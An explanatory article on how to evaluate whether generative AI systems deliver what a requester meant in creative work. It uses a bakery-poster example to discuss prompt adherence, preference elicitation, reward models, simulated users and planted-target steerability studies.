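# Measuring whether generative AI delivers what a person meant in creative work

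## What counts as delivering what a person meant

Intent fulfilment is how well a piece of work satisfies the intent of the person who asked for it. It has become a practical question with generative AI systems, which turn a written request (the prompt) into text, images, video or web pages. Anyone can check the answer to a sum or run a program's tests, but there is no such check for a poster, a story or a logo. Creative requests are common. Shen and Guestrin (2025), in *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*, compared four earlier analyses of language-model use and put the share of creative tasks at between 28 and 62 percent of prompts, using a broad definition that includes cover letters and slogans as well as stories.

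Suppose the owner of a bakery types "a warm poster for our autumn opening" into an image generator. She is the requester, the person whose goal the work should serve. The generator returns a handsome picture with maple leaves, candlelight, a pyramid of glazed pastries and the word "Opening" in gold script. The picture matches every word she typed, but it is wrong for the shop. The bakery sells rye loaves to people on their way to the bus, its front is blue and white, and by "warm" she meant friendly, not orange. The poster also lacks a date.

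Evaluators could judge this poster by at least five different things, which they often combine into one score. Prompt adherence is how closely the work matches the words of the prompt, which everyone can see. Stated preferences are what the owner says or picks when asked, such as choosing one draft over another, rating a draft seven out of ten, or asking for less orange. Her intent is what she wants the poster to be or do, including what she did not say and may not have settled yet. Her satisfaction is how she feels about the result, whether on delivery or a month later. Quality as judged by others is what designers, customers or online voters think of the poster.

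### How the five come apart

Most of the trouble with the bakery poster comes from the gap between the prompt and the intent. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification: a prompt omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent results possible. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products), put half of a task's list into each prompt, and checked the outputs against the whole list. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The models did well on format (70.7 percent) and badly on requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a weather warning (22.9 percent). The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest did best on unstated requirements, so the overall figure is probably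 higher now.

Better guessing helps only with what requesters have in common, though. A system can learn that a poster for an opening needs a date, but it can't infer a blue shopfront from other people's posters. Spelling everything out doesn't solve the problem either, because accuracy in the same study fell by as much as 19 percent as prompts included more requirements. Some requirements are also odd to spell out. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a minimalist image, which extra objects would spoil even though the prompt doesn't forbid them.

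A work can also follow the prompt but score lower on general appeal. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 ordinary captions and rewrote each to ask for something deliberately unattractive, such as murky light, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They generated an image from each version and gave both images, with the rewritten caption, to several models that score pictures. HPSv3, which learned its scoring from human preferences, gave the higher score to the image that fitted the rewritten caption in only 38.1 percent of cases, below the 50 percent expected by chance. CLIP-L, which measures only how well an image matches a text, did so in 91.3 percent. A language model judged which image fitted the caption, but it agreed closely with human raters. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while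 polished AI images typically score 10 to 15.

Professionals also separate prompt adherence from visual appeal when asked to. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues had creative professionals rate advertising images from one to five. In the final-edits stage, two image generators scored almost the same on prompt adherence (4.00 and 4.03) but very differently on visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97).

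A work can just as easily be good without being what the person meant, or the reverse. Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MindCopilot* that writers accept or reject a suggested continuation less for the quality of its prose than for how well it fits their own idea of the piece. The bakery poster is well made but doesn't fit what the person meant. A phone snapshot of the shopfront with the date in marker pen might fit, despite its poor quality.

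Stated preferences differ from the prompt because people can choose things they would never have thought to write. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows users alternative images and asks which is closer to what they want. One participant began with 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds of images, the description had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and a pale stone fireplace surround. Many images could match the original 21 words but have none of these added details.

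A stated preference may not reflect any intent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, received ratings of 10, 50 and 100. It classes such scores as non-attitudes, meaning ratings with no real preference behind them. The spread may partly reflect differences in how people use a 100-point scale. Still, a bakery owner who must rate twelve drafts will give twelve ratings whether or not she cares about the differences.

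What people choose can also differ from what satisfies them later. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 students two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters. About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies. Everyone then took one poster home. Twenty of the 21 students who hadn't given reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. Before choosing, the two groups liked the posters they went on to pick about equally, but when telephoned some 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied. The sample was small and entirely female, but the finding is a problem for anyone who asks requesters to justify their choice of draft, because preferences that shift under questioning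 are a poor standard for judging drafts.

Wilson and colleagues also questioned judging people's preferences against expert opinion. In earlier work, they had used expert ratings of strawberry jam to judge whether people chose well, but now they asked what harm there is if someone likes a different brand from the experts.

A person's satisfaction or dissatisfaction does not prove whether the work met the prompt or the intent. The owner's poster matches her words but leaves her unhappy. Similarly, one of Wen and colleagues' participants, who had to refine prompts by hand, reported getting the image they were going for but being "only about 65 percent satisfied", because they could not perfect it in the system. The owner might also love a poster that passers-by take for a candle advertisement, even though it fails to fill the shop on opening day, as she intended. People also judge their own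 work generously. Lima and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, ran a competition with 432 people, some making AI images and others evaluating them, and found that the makers favoured their own images on quality and creativity. The effect was stronger when the ratings decided who won money, so some of it may have been tactical.

### Why there is no answer key

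Many different posters could serve the bakery equally well. Shen and Guestrin define creative composition as making something new within given constraints, without a single correct answer. They point out that the short versions of two well-known language-model test suites leave out such tasks because those versions score against one reference answer. Deciding how much freedom a request leaves also takes judgement. Ban and colleagues use the prompt "create an image of a country road in an Impressionist style", where adding a woman or some flowers is a legitimate choice. They had a language model sort prompts into strict, neutral and open. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the model on 77.8 percent of them, or 89.5 percent when the only question was whether a prompt was strict.

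The owner has the last word on what she meant, but that authority has limits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends, what their behaviour reveals they prefer, or what they would want if they were rational and informed. The informed standard gives a designer grounds to object to gold script that nobody can read from across the street. It also means that someone other than the owner decides what she would want, and a system that reasons this way can find grounds to overrule her. Behaviour is a weak guide too, because it gives reliable information only about choices people actually face, and a baker seldom commissions posters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends, in general terms, a more modest view that treats preferences as evidence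 of the values and reasons behind them rather than as the target itself. On this view, the owner's "less orange" is a clue to what she wants rather than an order to desaturate everything.

When evaluators can't ask the requester, they can judge the work as a hypothetical client would. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, evaluators compare the result with a human professional's version and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Such a client would notice the missing date but might well accept the maple leaves.

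The hardest obstacle is that the intent may not exist yet in any finished form. Wen and colleagues write the ideal prompt as

x* = argmax E[U(y)],

where y is an image the system generates from a prompt x, U(y) is how well that image fits this user's hidden intent, and E is the average over the images the prompt might yield. The formula treats the intent as hidden but fixed. Their own participants suggest otherwise: one said the questions "helped me tease out details I had not thought of". If the intent takes shape while the system is asking, a high score at the end partly measures agreement with a goal that the questions helped to form. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) makes a related complaint about tools that polish prompts, which generally work only for people who arrive with a concrete direction in mind. Wen and colleagues found no standard measure of fit with intent for open-ended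 tasks and wrote their own questionnaire.

### The basic tools

The simplest instrument is the pairwise comparison: show someone two works and ask which is better. It spares people the trouble of deciding what a seven means. To turn many such choices into scores, evaluators commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each work a number and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

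where a and b are the two scores. If one bakery poster scores 1 and another scores 0, the first should win 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73 percent of votes. Only the gap matters, so scores of 6 and 5 give the same result. Fitting the formula means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Public leaderboards usually stretch the scores onto the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 69 points, the gain Ban and colleagues report for one image generator after further training, means winning about 60 percent of the time.

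The formula cannot represent opposing preferences within a group. If half the neighbourhood loves the gold poster and hates the blue one, and the other half feels the reverse, both posters get the same score, as they would if nobody preferred either.

A reward model uses such votes to predict which works people would prefer when nobody has voted on them. It scores an output against its prompt, and its developers adjust it until the gaps between scores predict human choices. Ban and colleagues trained theirs on about 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators. They found that a model of this kind learns general appeal but largely misses details specific to the prompt, because few votes depend on them. It also learns voters' habits. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that image reward models favour attractive faces whatever the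 caption.

Embedding similarity doesn't require votes on the pictures being scored. A model converts each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the evaluator measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. CLIP, which was trained to give matching images and texts similar embeddings, provides one of the five scores that *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) combines to imitate different tastes. Other models compare one image with another, which requires a reference image. The size of a measured improvement can depend heavily on the model. When Wen and colleagues added their questions to a set of poster tasks, similarity to the reference images rose by 83.7 percent on DINOv2 and by 8.6 percent on DreamSim. They also warn that for designs with lettering, such measures may detect only that the right kind of object is present, so a poster with the wrong opening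 date could score almost as well as one with the right date.

An automatic judge is a model that assesses work in a person's place. It can be either a reward model or a language model with written instructions, which can answer a checklist or pick a winner. These judges do well on narrow questions. Yang and colleagues found 95.6 percent agreement between people and language-model judges on whether an output met a specific requirement. Judging whether a writer should accept a suggestion is harder. Fang and colleagues compared judges with experts on this question in about 1,200 cases. GPT-5.1, giving one overall verdict, matched the experts 78.3 percent of the time, but its kappa was 0.063. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can be low even when the percentage is high, because a judge can often match the experts by giving the more common answer most of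 the time.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the requester, usually with a full description of the goal that the system under test cannot see. Wen and colleagues gave theirs a target image or a written brief and had it answer the system's questions. This makes testing cheap and repeatable, but simulated users are too easy to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and scored 31 simulators on how closely they resembled those people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Simulators gave all their information at the start, seldom objected to mistakes and rated the service too highly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that testing with simulated shoppers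 overestimated AI agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Customers in these studies knew which flight or refund they wanted, but a real bakery owner has difficulty working out what they want, and a simulated one with a complete brief skips that step.

Each possible judge of the bakery poster can therefore answer a different question.

| Judge | Question this judge can answer | What remains open |
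|---|---|---|
| Requester | Is this what I meant, and am I happy with it? | Whether it will work on customers; whether she will still like it next month |
| Stand-in client | Would a reasonable client accept this for the brief? | Anything the owner wanted and left out of the brief |
| Professional panel | Is it competent, usable and well made? | Which of several competent posters suits this shop |
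| Crowd | Which poster do more people like? | Whether those people resemble the owner or her customers |
| Model | Does it meet these written criteria, or resemble what people chose before? | Whether the criteria or past choices fit this owner |

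## Testing a system against a target the evaluator has chosen

An evaluator cannot see the picture in the bakery owner's head, but can give another person a picture and check whether they can reproduce it with the system. A goal assigned in this way is a planted target. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) used planted targets to test both image generators and language models in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*.

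To test an image generator, the evaluator first uses it to produce a target image from a caption that the participant never sees. The participant looks at the image and has five attempts to reproduce it with the same system, revising the prompt between attempts. People who took no part in the prompting then rate how closely the results match the target.

### Producibility and steerability

The owner's poster may disappoint her because the generator can't make the one she wants, whoever writes the prompt, or because it can but none of her prompts produce it. The first is a failure of what Vafa and colleagues call producibility, the quality and breadth of what a system can generate. The second is a failure of steerability, how well people can guide the system to the best of those outputs for their goal.

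They separate the two with a short piece of algebra. Let r(x) be the value of an output x to one person with one goal. Let X be all possible outputs, S the outputs this system can generate, and h the one the person ends up with. Write r\*(X) and r\*(S) for the highest value available in each set. The person has lost r\*(X) − r(h) compared with the ideal. Adding and subtracting r\*(S) splits the loss in two:

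r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)].

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Neither can be negative, because everything in S is also in X, and h is in S.

Suppose the ideal poster is worth 10 points to the owner, the best one the generator could make is worth 9, and the one she gets is worth 5. She loses one point to producibility, because the generator can't make the ideal poster, and four to steerability, because her prompts didn't get the best poster it could make. A generator that could make a wider range of posters but responded no better to her prompts would not recover those four points.

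When the target is a real person's intention, an evaluator can ask that person to score the output they got, but has no way to learn the best score the generator could have reached, because that would mean searching everything it can make. *GenCtrl* tackles a related problem. It estimates which outputs a person could steer a model to through dialogue, with an error bound that depends on the number of samples.

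With a planted target, the evaluator can skip the search. The evaluator defines value as closeness to the target t, so that r(x) = −d(t, x), where d is how different two images look to people. The highest possible value is zero, for a perfect match, and the system can reach it because the target came from the system. Both r\*(X) and r\*(S) are therefore zero, the producibility gap disappears, and the whole loss is d(t, h), which human raters can judge. In the poster example, the best poster the system can produce is now worth 10 instead of 9, so a result worth 5 has lost all five points to steering.

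Targets from elsewhere don't have this property. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave 1,893 people at least ten tries to reproduce one of 15 images, mostly from stock-photo sites. Participants used either DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Those with DALL-E 3 came 0.19 standard deviations closer. When the researchers reran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, they got about half of this gain. The other half came from people writing different prompts with DALL-E 3, which were 24 percent longer on average. The rerun separates the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, but it doesn't separate producibility from steerability. An old prompt may do better on a new model because the model can draw more things or because it follows the same words more closely.

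Steerability means little by itself, because a system that can make only one poster is perfectly steerable. Vafa and colleagues limited the random seeds available to one image generator. A seed is a number that sets an image's random starting point, so a new seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. With fewer seeds, participants came closer to targets made by the restricted system, but the system came less close to images made by other generators.

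### The image study

The main experiment covered ten image generators, including DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Flux. Vafa and colleagues made 554 goal images from randomly chosen captions and recruited 277 participants, who made five attempts at each goal and produced 2,770 images in total. The researchers then collected 18,550 ratings from other people.

For one question, raters said how satisfied they would be if they had wanted the goal image and received the participant's version. They rated 60 percent of attempts as unsatisfactory. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27 percent and "very satisfied" with 10 percent. These answers are guesses about satisfaction, because the raters had no use for either image.

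Revising the prompt helped only a little. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62 percent of cases, where 50 percent would mean no progress. The figure ranged from 51 percent for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74 percent for Photon-flash, with a standard error of about four or five points for each model.

Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the participants were simply describing the goal badly. They showed raters a prompt and asked whether it better described the goal or the image the system had made from that prompt. Raters chose the goal for 54 percent of first prompts and 62 percent of fifth prompts. Participants' descriptions were therefore often better than the images they got, and much of the detail they added later seems never to have appeared in those images.

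Chance also accounts for some of the distance. Participants did not know the seed behind the goal image, so even the original caption would usually have given them a somewhat different picture. When the researchers let people choose seeds in a further survey, average similarity hardly changed (0.674 against 0.672). This doesn't show the highest similarity participants could have reached, because people choosing among billions of seeds are unlikely to find the right one. An evaluator repeating the test could estimate that limit by running the original caption with new seeds and asking raters how close those images come to the goal. Without that estimate, it is hard to say how much of the 60 percent a better interface could remove.

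### Separating learning from repeated tries

Participants' best image scored 23 percent higher than their first on DreamSim, which estimates how similar two pictures look to people. This gain alone does not show that they learned to steer the system, because the best of five attempts will usually beat the first even if nobody learns anything. If the scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of five would exceed the first by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

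Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the language model GPT-4o rewrote prompts without seeing the goal or any of the generated pictures. They sampled 100 of the participants' sessions, gave GPT-4o only the first prompt from each and asked for four more detailed variations. They then made an image from each variation, took the image closest to the goal and measured its gain over the participant's first image, counting any loss as zero.

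Blind rewriting achieved 52 percent of the human improvement with the same number of tries as the participants, and 87 percent with 20 rewrites. That increase, about 1.7 times, is close to what repetition alone would produce. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best of 21 images (the first plus 20 rewrites) beats the first by 1.89 standard deviations, about 1.6 times the gain from the best of five.

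The 52 percent may reflect more than luck. GPT-4o had to add detail, and longer descriptions may help whatever the goal is. The process was also blind to the goal only until the images existed, because the scoring then compared them with the goal and picked the closest one. A requester would have to pick the image herself. If she can, the gain is real, and a bakery owner who picks the best of five drafts is better off whether or not she learned anything.

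The control matters when someone claims that feedback caused the improvement. A design tool's developer might report that users' posters got better over five rounds of conversation. Without a comparison against five unguided variations, the same improvement could have occurred even if the tool used nothing users said after the first message. Comparing the last attempt with the first, as in the 62 percent figure, avoids the bias of choosing the best attempt afterwards. It still can't show that seeing the earlier pictures caused the improvement, since a longer prompt might have done as well from the start.

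*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) compares correcting an image step by step, using automated feedback, with generating separate images in parallel. It uses newer models than Vafa and colleagues had. On prompts that combine several required elements, stepwise correction did better with all three models tested, Qwen-Image, Nano-Banana and GPT-Image. On the more complex prompts, the share that Qwen-Image solved rose by over 15 percent. In a further comparison with the total fixed at 16 images, two parallel runs of eight steps generally did better than using all 16 on either method alone. However, no person guided the corrections in these tests, and the prompt already stated the goal.

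### The headline study

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone to create the goal. Participants saw both headlines, then had five attempts to instruct the same model to turn the original into the goal. They could not use words that appeared only in the goal, so that they could not simply dictate it. The study had 62 participants, 118 goal headlines and 2,030 ratings from a separate group of 70 people.

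Raters were very satisfied with the result about 17 percent of the time. They judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first in 47 percent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

One participant's attempts show how revision can lead away from a goal. The original headline was about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before, and the goal contained the phrase "A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for the tone of a sceptical scientific article and got a headline containing both "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant then asked for something more artistic, then less scientific, then plainer, and by the fifth attempt both phrases were gone.

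The ban on words makes this study harder to apply to ordinary writing, where a person who wants "Critical Analysis" in a headline can normally just ask for it. The results therefore probably overstate how hard it is to get a particular headline. They are more informative about conveying style and tone indirectly, which writers also need to do.

### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

If people struggle to describe a picture, they might do better by choosing between images. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 participants, all using Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open model whose internal workings the researchers could alter. One group rewrote prompts as before. Others wrote a single prompt, then in each of four rounds chose between keeping their current image and switching to one of two variations of it.

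The system made each variation by mixing fresh random noise into the noise the current image started from. More fresh noise meant a bigger change. In one version of the test, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to decide how big a change to offer in each round. Human participants would have been too expensive for 60,000 training runs, so a program took their place and always chose the image closest to the goal.

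Some goals in the test were images made from everyday captions, which came from the same source as in the main study. Others were geometric tile patterns, which are harder to describe in words. The table shows how often the final image was closer to the goal than the first image was, as measured by DreamSim.

| Method | Images from captions | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
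| Choosing among random variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing among variations sized by the trained system | 74.2% | 70.7% |

For both sets of goals, the average gain in similarity was more than twice as large with the trained system as with rewritten prompts. With random variations, it was 1.6 times as large as with rewritten prompts for the captioned images and 1.8 times as large for the tiles. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later in 2025, Vafa and colleagues credit the doubling to simple image-based steering and no longer mention reinforcement learning.

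Part of the advantage may come from the rules of the comparison. People choosing pictures could keep their current image if both suggestions were worse. People rewriting prompts got a new image each time, and their last one counted even if an earlier one was better. Letting them submit their favourite of the five images would have been fairer. DreamSim was also used both to train the system and to score it, so human ratings would be a useful check.

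### Newer systems

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested here. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 2026) compares systems such as GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2 Max. Such systems can edit an existing picture, so a person can ask for a bluer shopfront without starting again. In the main study by Vafa and colleagues, every revised prompt produced a new image. The 60 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people fail with current tools.

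Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on the 2026 generators. The closest study is *AtelierEval* (2026), which measures how well people and language models write prompts. It includes 120 tasks in which 48 people and eight language models had to reproduce a target image with a single prompt. The generators included GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, both newer than any in the earlier study. An automatic judge checked each image against a list of 10 to 20 features of the target, and only the best of four images counted towards the score.

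On GPT-Image-1, novices' prompts met 43.8 percent of these checks and skilled users' prompts met 70.4 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model that can see images, reached 77.5 percent when told to reason in a structured way. Any steerability score therefore depends on who writes the prompts. Participants couldn't try again after seeing a result, so the study can't show whether newer systems have made revision more productive.

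Its targets came from photographs, generated images and manual drafts, so the producibility problem arises again. To address this, two experts each tried to reproduce every target, and the test included a task only if both satisfied the entire checklist at least once. This shows that someone could reach each included target, though not necessarily with every generator in the study.

*AtelierEval* also argues against drawing the target from one model and holding its seed fixed. Its reasons are that many commercial systems don't let users set the seed, that small changes of wording can alter the picture greatly even with the same seed, and that success may reflect skill at recovering one model's prompts. The first two objections don't apply to the main study by Vafa and colleagues, which didn't fix the seed. The third applies if the aim is to measure a person's general skill, but not if it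 is to measure one system's steerability, because that result should depend on the system.

The choice of targets affects the score in either design. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) points out that tests built from typical chat requests or web text favour common combinations of goals. For example, people often want a text to be longer and more formal, but seldom shorter and more formal. A system could score well on such a test while failing everyone who wants the rare combination. Random image captions may be similarly biased towards scenes that are easy to name.

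### What a visible target leaves out

In a planted-target test, a participant with the goal on the screen knows all their requirements from the start, as does the simulated user of Wen and colleagues. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes the more usual situation, in which the set of requirements grows during a conversation, written I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T. In its example, someone asks for a poem about an animal, sees one about a dog and realises that they want the poem to be about a pet. Until then, they could not have answered a question about which pet.

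The participant also has no alternatives to weigh. *Mylar* argues that a range of possibilities may help more than a single answer while someone's intentions are still forming, and *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) suggests that systems should offer varied candidates early on and confirm details once the goal is stable. A planted target tests only the later stage. A system that showed the bakery owner four very different posters might be very useful to her but still score badly with a participant who needed one particular poster.

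A participant also cannot accept a pleasant surprise. The score r(x) = −d(t, x) is highest at the target, so any departure from the target lowers it. The owner might ask for a shopfront, get a picture of a hand passing a loaf through a bus window and prefer it at once, but in the test that picture would be a failure.

Testing against a chosen target affects what evaluators conclude about a feature. Jahani and colleagues gave one group a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them, usually adding detail. The rewriting removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. It often added extraneous details or slightly changed the meaning, which is a problem when the task is to copy a picture. Someone with a vague request and no fixed picture in mind might welcome some of those additions. The result is therefore strong evidence against hidden rewriting for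 people who know exactly what they want, but only weak evidence about its effect on everyone else.

A visible target makes the task easier by giving participants something to compare each draft with, but harder by committing them to details they would never have chosen. Participants in *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of tools for exploring textures, praised the image generator Nano Banana for its control when they could put a clear target into words. They also named finding the words as the main difficulty, and one complained that prompts "can only express what is already in my head". When the evaluator supplies a picture as the target, participants still have to find words to describe it. Failure rates in such tests could therefore be higher or lower than when people pursue their own goals.

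Similarity scores also penalise differences that nobody would mind. If the target shows three loaves facing left and the result shows them facing right, the result may serve the bakery just as well, but it is a worse copy. *AtelierEval* reduces this problem with checklists that cover the main objects, their arrangement and the style, and any picture that has them passes. For a dreamlike scene of a cloud above a circular stage, the list includes the pink and teal pillars and the reflections in the water, but not the exact number of pillars. Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list. The bakery owner may care a great deal about the shade of blue but not about which way the loaves face, and a checklist writer who has never met her would have to guess her preferences.

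## Drawing out and measuring a goal that only the requester holds

Without a planted target, a system has to learn the bakery owner's goal from her. It can show her pictures and ask which comes closest to what she wants. Participants in the planted-target study by Vafa and colleagues also chose between pictures, but they could see the goal on the screen. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* argues that such choices are usually more reliable than scores.

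### Learning from a choice

The system starts with a probability for each goal the person might have. It asks the person to choose between the options that should reduce uncertainty about the goal most, then raises the probability of every goal that fits the choice and lowers the others. It repeats this until one goal has a fairly high probability or the person wants to stop.

Suppose the owner wants either a plain blue poster or a rustic painted one, and the system gives each style a probability of 0.5. It shows her one of each. Assume that people pick the style they prefer 80 percent of the time, and otherwise slip, perhaps because the other picture has nicer bread in it. She picks the blue one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

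P(blue) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

The system shows her another pair, and she picks blue again:

P(blue) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

If she had picked the rustic poster the second time, the probability would have gone back to 0.5.

A system can use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, to decide when to ask about something else. Two equally likely styles have an entropy of 1 bit. If the requester's first choice shifts their probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20, entropy falls to 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28. A second choice of the same kind removes only 0.18 bits on average, and a choice between two blue posters would reveal nothing about style. The system may then learn more by asking about something still undecided, such as whether the poster should show people.

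These numbers depend on fragile assumptions. If people pick their preferred style only 60 percent of the time, two consistent choices bring the probability to 0.69 instead of 0.94. The calculation also assumes that mistaken choices are independent, but if both blue posters had the nicer bread, the second choice adds little evidence about style. And if the owner really wants a photograph of her shop, the system can still assign a probability of 0.94 to a style she doesn't want.

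### Adaptive Prompt Elicitation

Wen and colleagues' system, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, has to handle far more than two possibilities. It describes an intent as a list of visual features with a value for each, such as "lighting: golden hour". The list starts with what the person's prompt states. A language model then suggests other features that might matter, given what is on the list. For a portrait, it might suggest gaze direction, which would make no sense for a landscape.

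Too many complete intents fit a short list to write them all down, so the language model writes a sample. If six of the ten bakery posters it describes are photographs, the system estimates a 60 percent chance that the person wants a photograph. These starting estimates reflect what the language model treats as typical, so the system may need to ask someone with unusual taste more questions to correct them.

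The system scores each possible question as

score = α × H,

where H is the entropy of the answer and α is how much the feature affects the fit of the final image. Suppose two colour schemes are equally likely, which gives 1 bit, and colour has a weight of 0.8. The score is 0.8. Four equally likely borders give 2 bits, but if the border has a weight of only 0.1, the score is 0.2. The system asks about colour, even though it is less certain about the border.

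The system asks the question by generating one picture for each answer, using the same random seed and settings so that the pictures differ mainly in that feature. The person clicks on a picture or chooses "Other" and types an answer. The system adds the answer to the list as a settled fact. It doesn't allow for mistaken answers, as the bakery example did, but the person can correct the list at any time. When the person asks for an image, a language model turns the list into a prompt, following guidelines it wrote for that image generator.

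Tests with simulated users suggest that asking questions matters more than the formula for choosing them. On 29 professional design tasks, DINOv2 similarity to the reference images was 0.471 with the original prompts, 0.596 when a language model chose the questions without the formula, and 0.613 with the formula. The confidence intervals for the last two figures overlap widely.

Wen and colleagues then gave 128 people each a task with room for their own ideas, such as designing an ideal room, an app icon or an event poster. Half used the system and half rewrote prompts by hand, for up to 15 minutes. Afterwards they completed the researchers' own four-part questionnaire. In each part, they rated one favourable and one unfavourable statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers reversed the scores for the unfavourable ones.

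| Subject of the statements | Rewriting by hand | Adaptive Prompt Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how to get the desired image | 4.45 | 5.48 |
| Giving the system the right input | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Clarifying one's own intention | 3.88 | 4.91 |
| Imagining other images that would fit the goal | 4.81 | 5.59 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The totals were 18.23 and 21.84, which Wen and colleagues report as a 19.8 percent improvement in perceived alignment. The percentage looks large partly because the lowest possible total is 4, not 0. The gain of 3.6 points is 15 percent of the range of possible totals.

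The questionnaire mostly measures how helpful people found the system. Only one of the eight statements directly addresses whether the image missed the person's aim, and it combines this with a second claim, that the system led the person away from what they wanted, so someone who agreed with only half of it would have no good answer. Another statement, "The system helped me clarify what I wanted from the image", favours any system that asks questions. A separate rating of how well the final image matched the person's aim would have measured intent fulfilment better.

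People using the system needed an average of 4.88 rounds of image generation to get a satisfactory result, compared with 8.06 for those working by hand. They also answered about 11 visual questions each, and the system had to generate pictures for those too. The two groups reported similar workloads. Participants rated 53 percent of the questions as useful. The comparison group received no questions, so the human study can't show whether the formula chose better questions than a language model would have on its own.

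The questions may also partly replace skill. Among people working by hand, those who used image generators at least weekly gave an average total of 19.73, and the rest gave 17.56. With the system, the two averages were almost identical (21.80 and 21.86). The study was too small to confirm this pattern.

### Choosing whole pictures

A system can also let people click on whole pictures they like instead of asking them about separate features. Li, Liao and Holz (2026) tested one such system, APPO, in *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*. The person writes a prompt naming the objects that must appear, sees nine images and selects any that come close to what they want. A language model compares the prompts behind the selected and rejected images. For the next round, it keeps the selected prompts, rewrites some rejected ones to resemble them, and creates new ones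 by combining and altering those selected. If the rewritten prompts become too similar to the selected ones, it makes larger alterations to keep the nine images from looking alike.

Sixteen people tried APPO and three alternatives: a tool for editing prompts, a system that took written feedback, and one that asked written questions. With each system, they first reproduced a picture and then made one of their own. On average, they were satisfied after fewer than four rounds with APPO and more than six with the editing tool. Written feedback took about as many rounds as APPO but considerably more time, and written questions also took longer. Participants reported less mental effort with APPO but felt less able to express themselves.

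In two of the 32 trials with APPO, the participant didn't reach a satisfactory image within ten rounds. Both participants were pursuing their own goals. One wanted Jörmungandr, the sea serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember the name and described a big creature with a long, coiled body. APPO generated several fantasy animals but never the right one. The other participant selected several images, each for a different feature, hoping that the system would combine those features, but it couldn't identify which ones had led to the selections.

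*Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to deal with such mixed signals. It tracks 26 features separately, settling overall style and mood first, then composition and lighting, then details such as contrast. A vision model labels each picture, and the system calculates whether people select pictures with a given feature more often than pictures without it.

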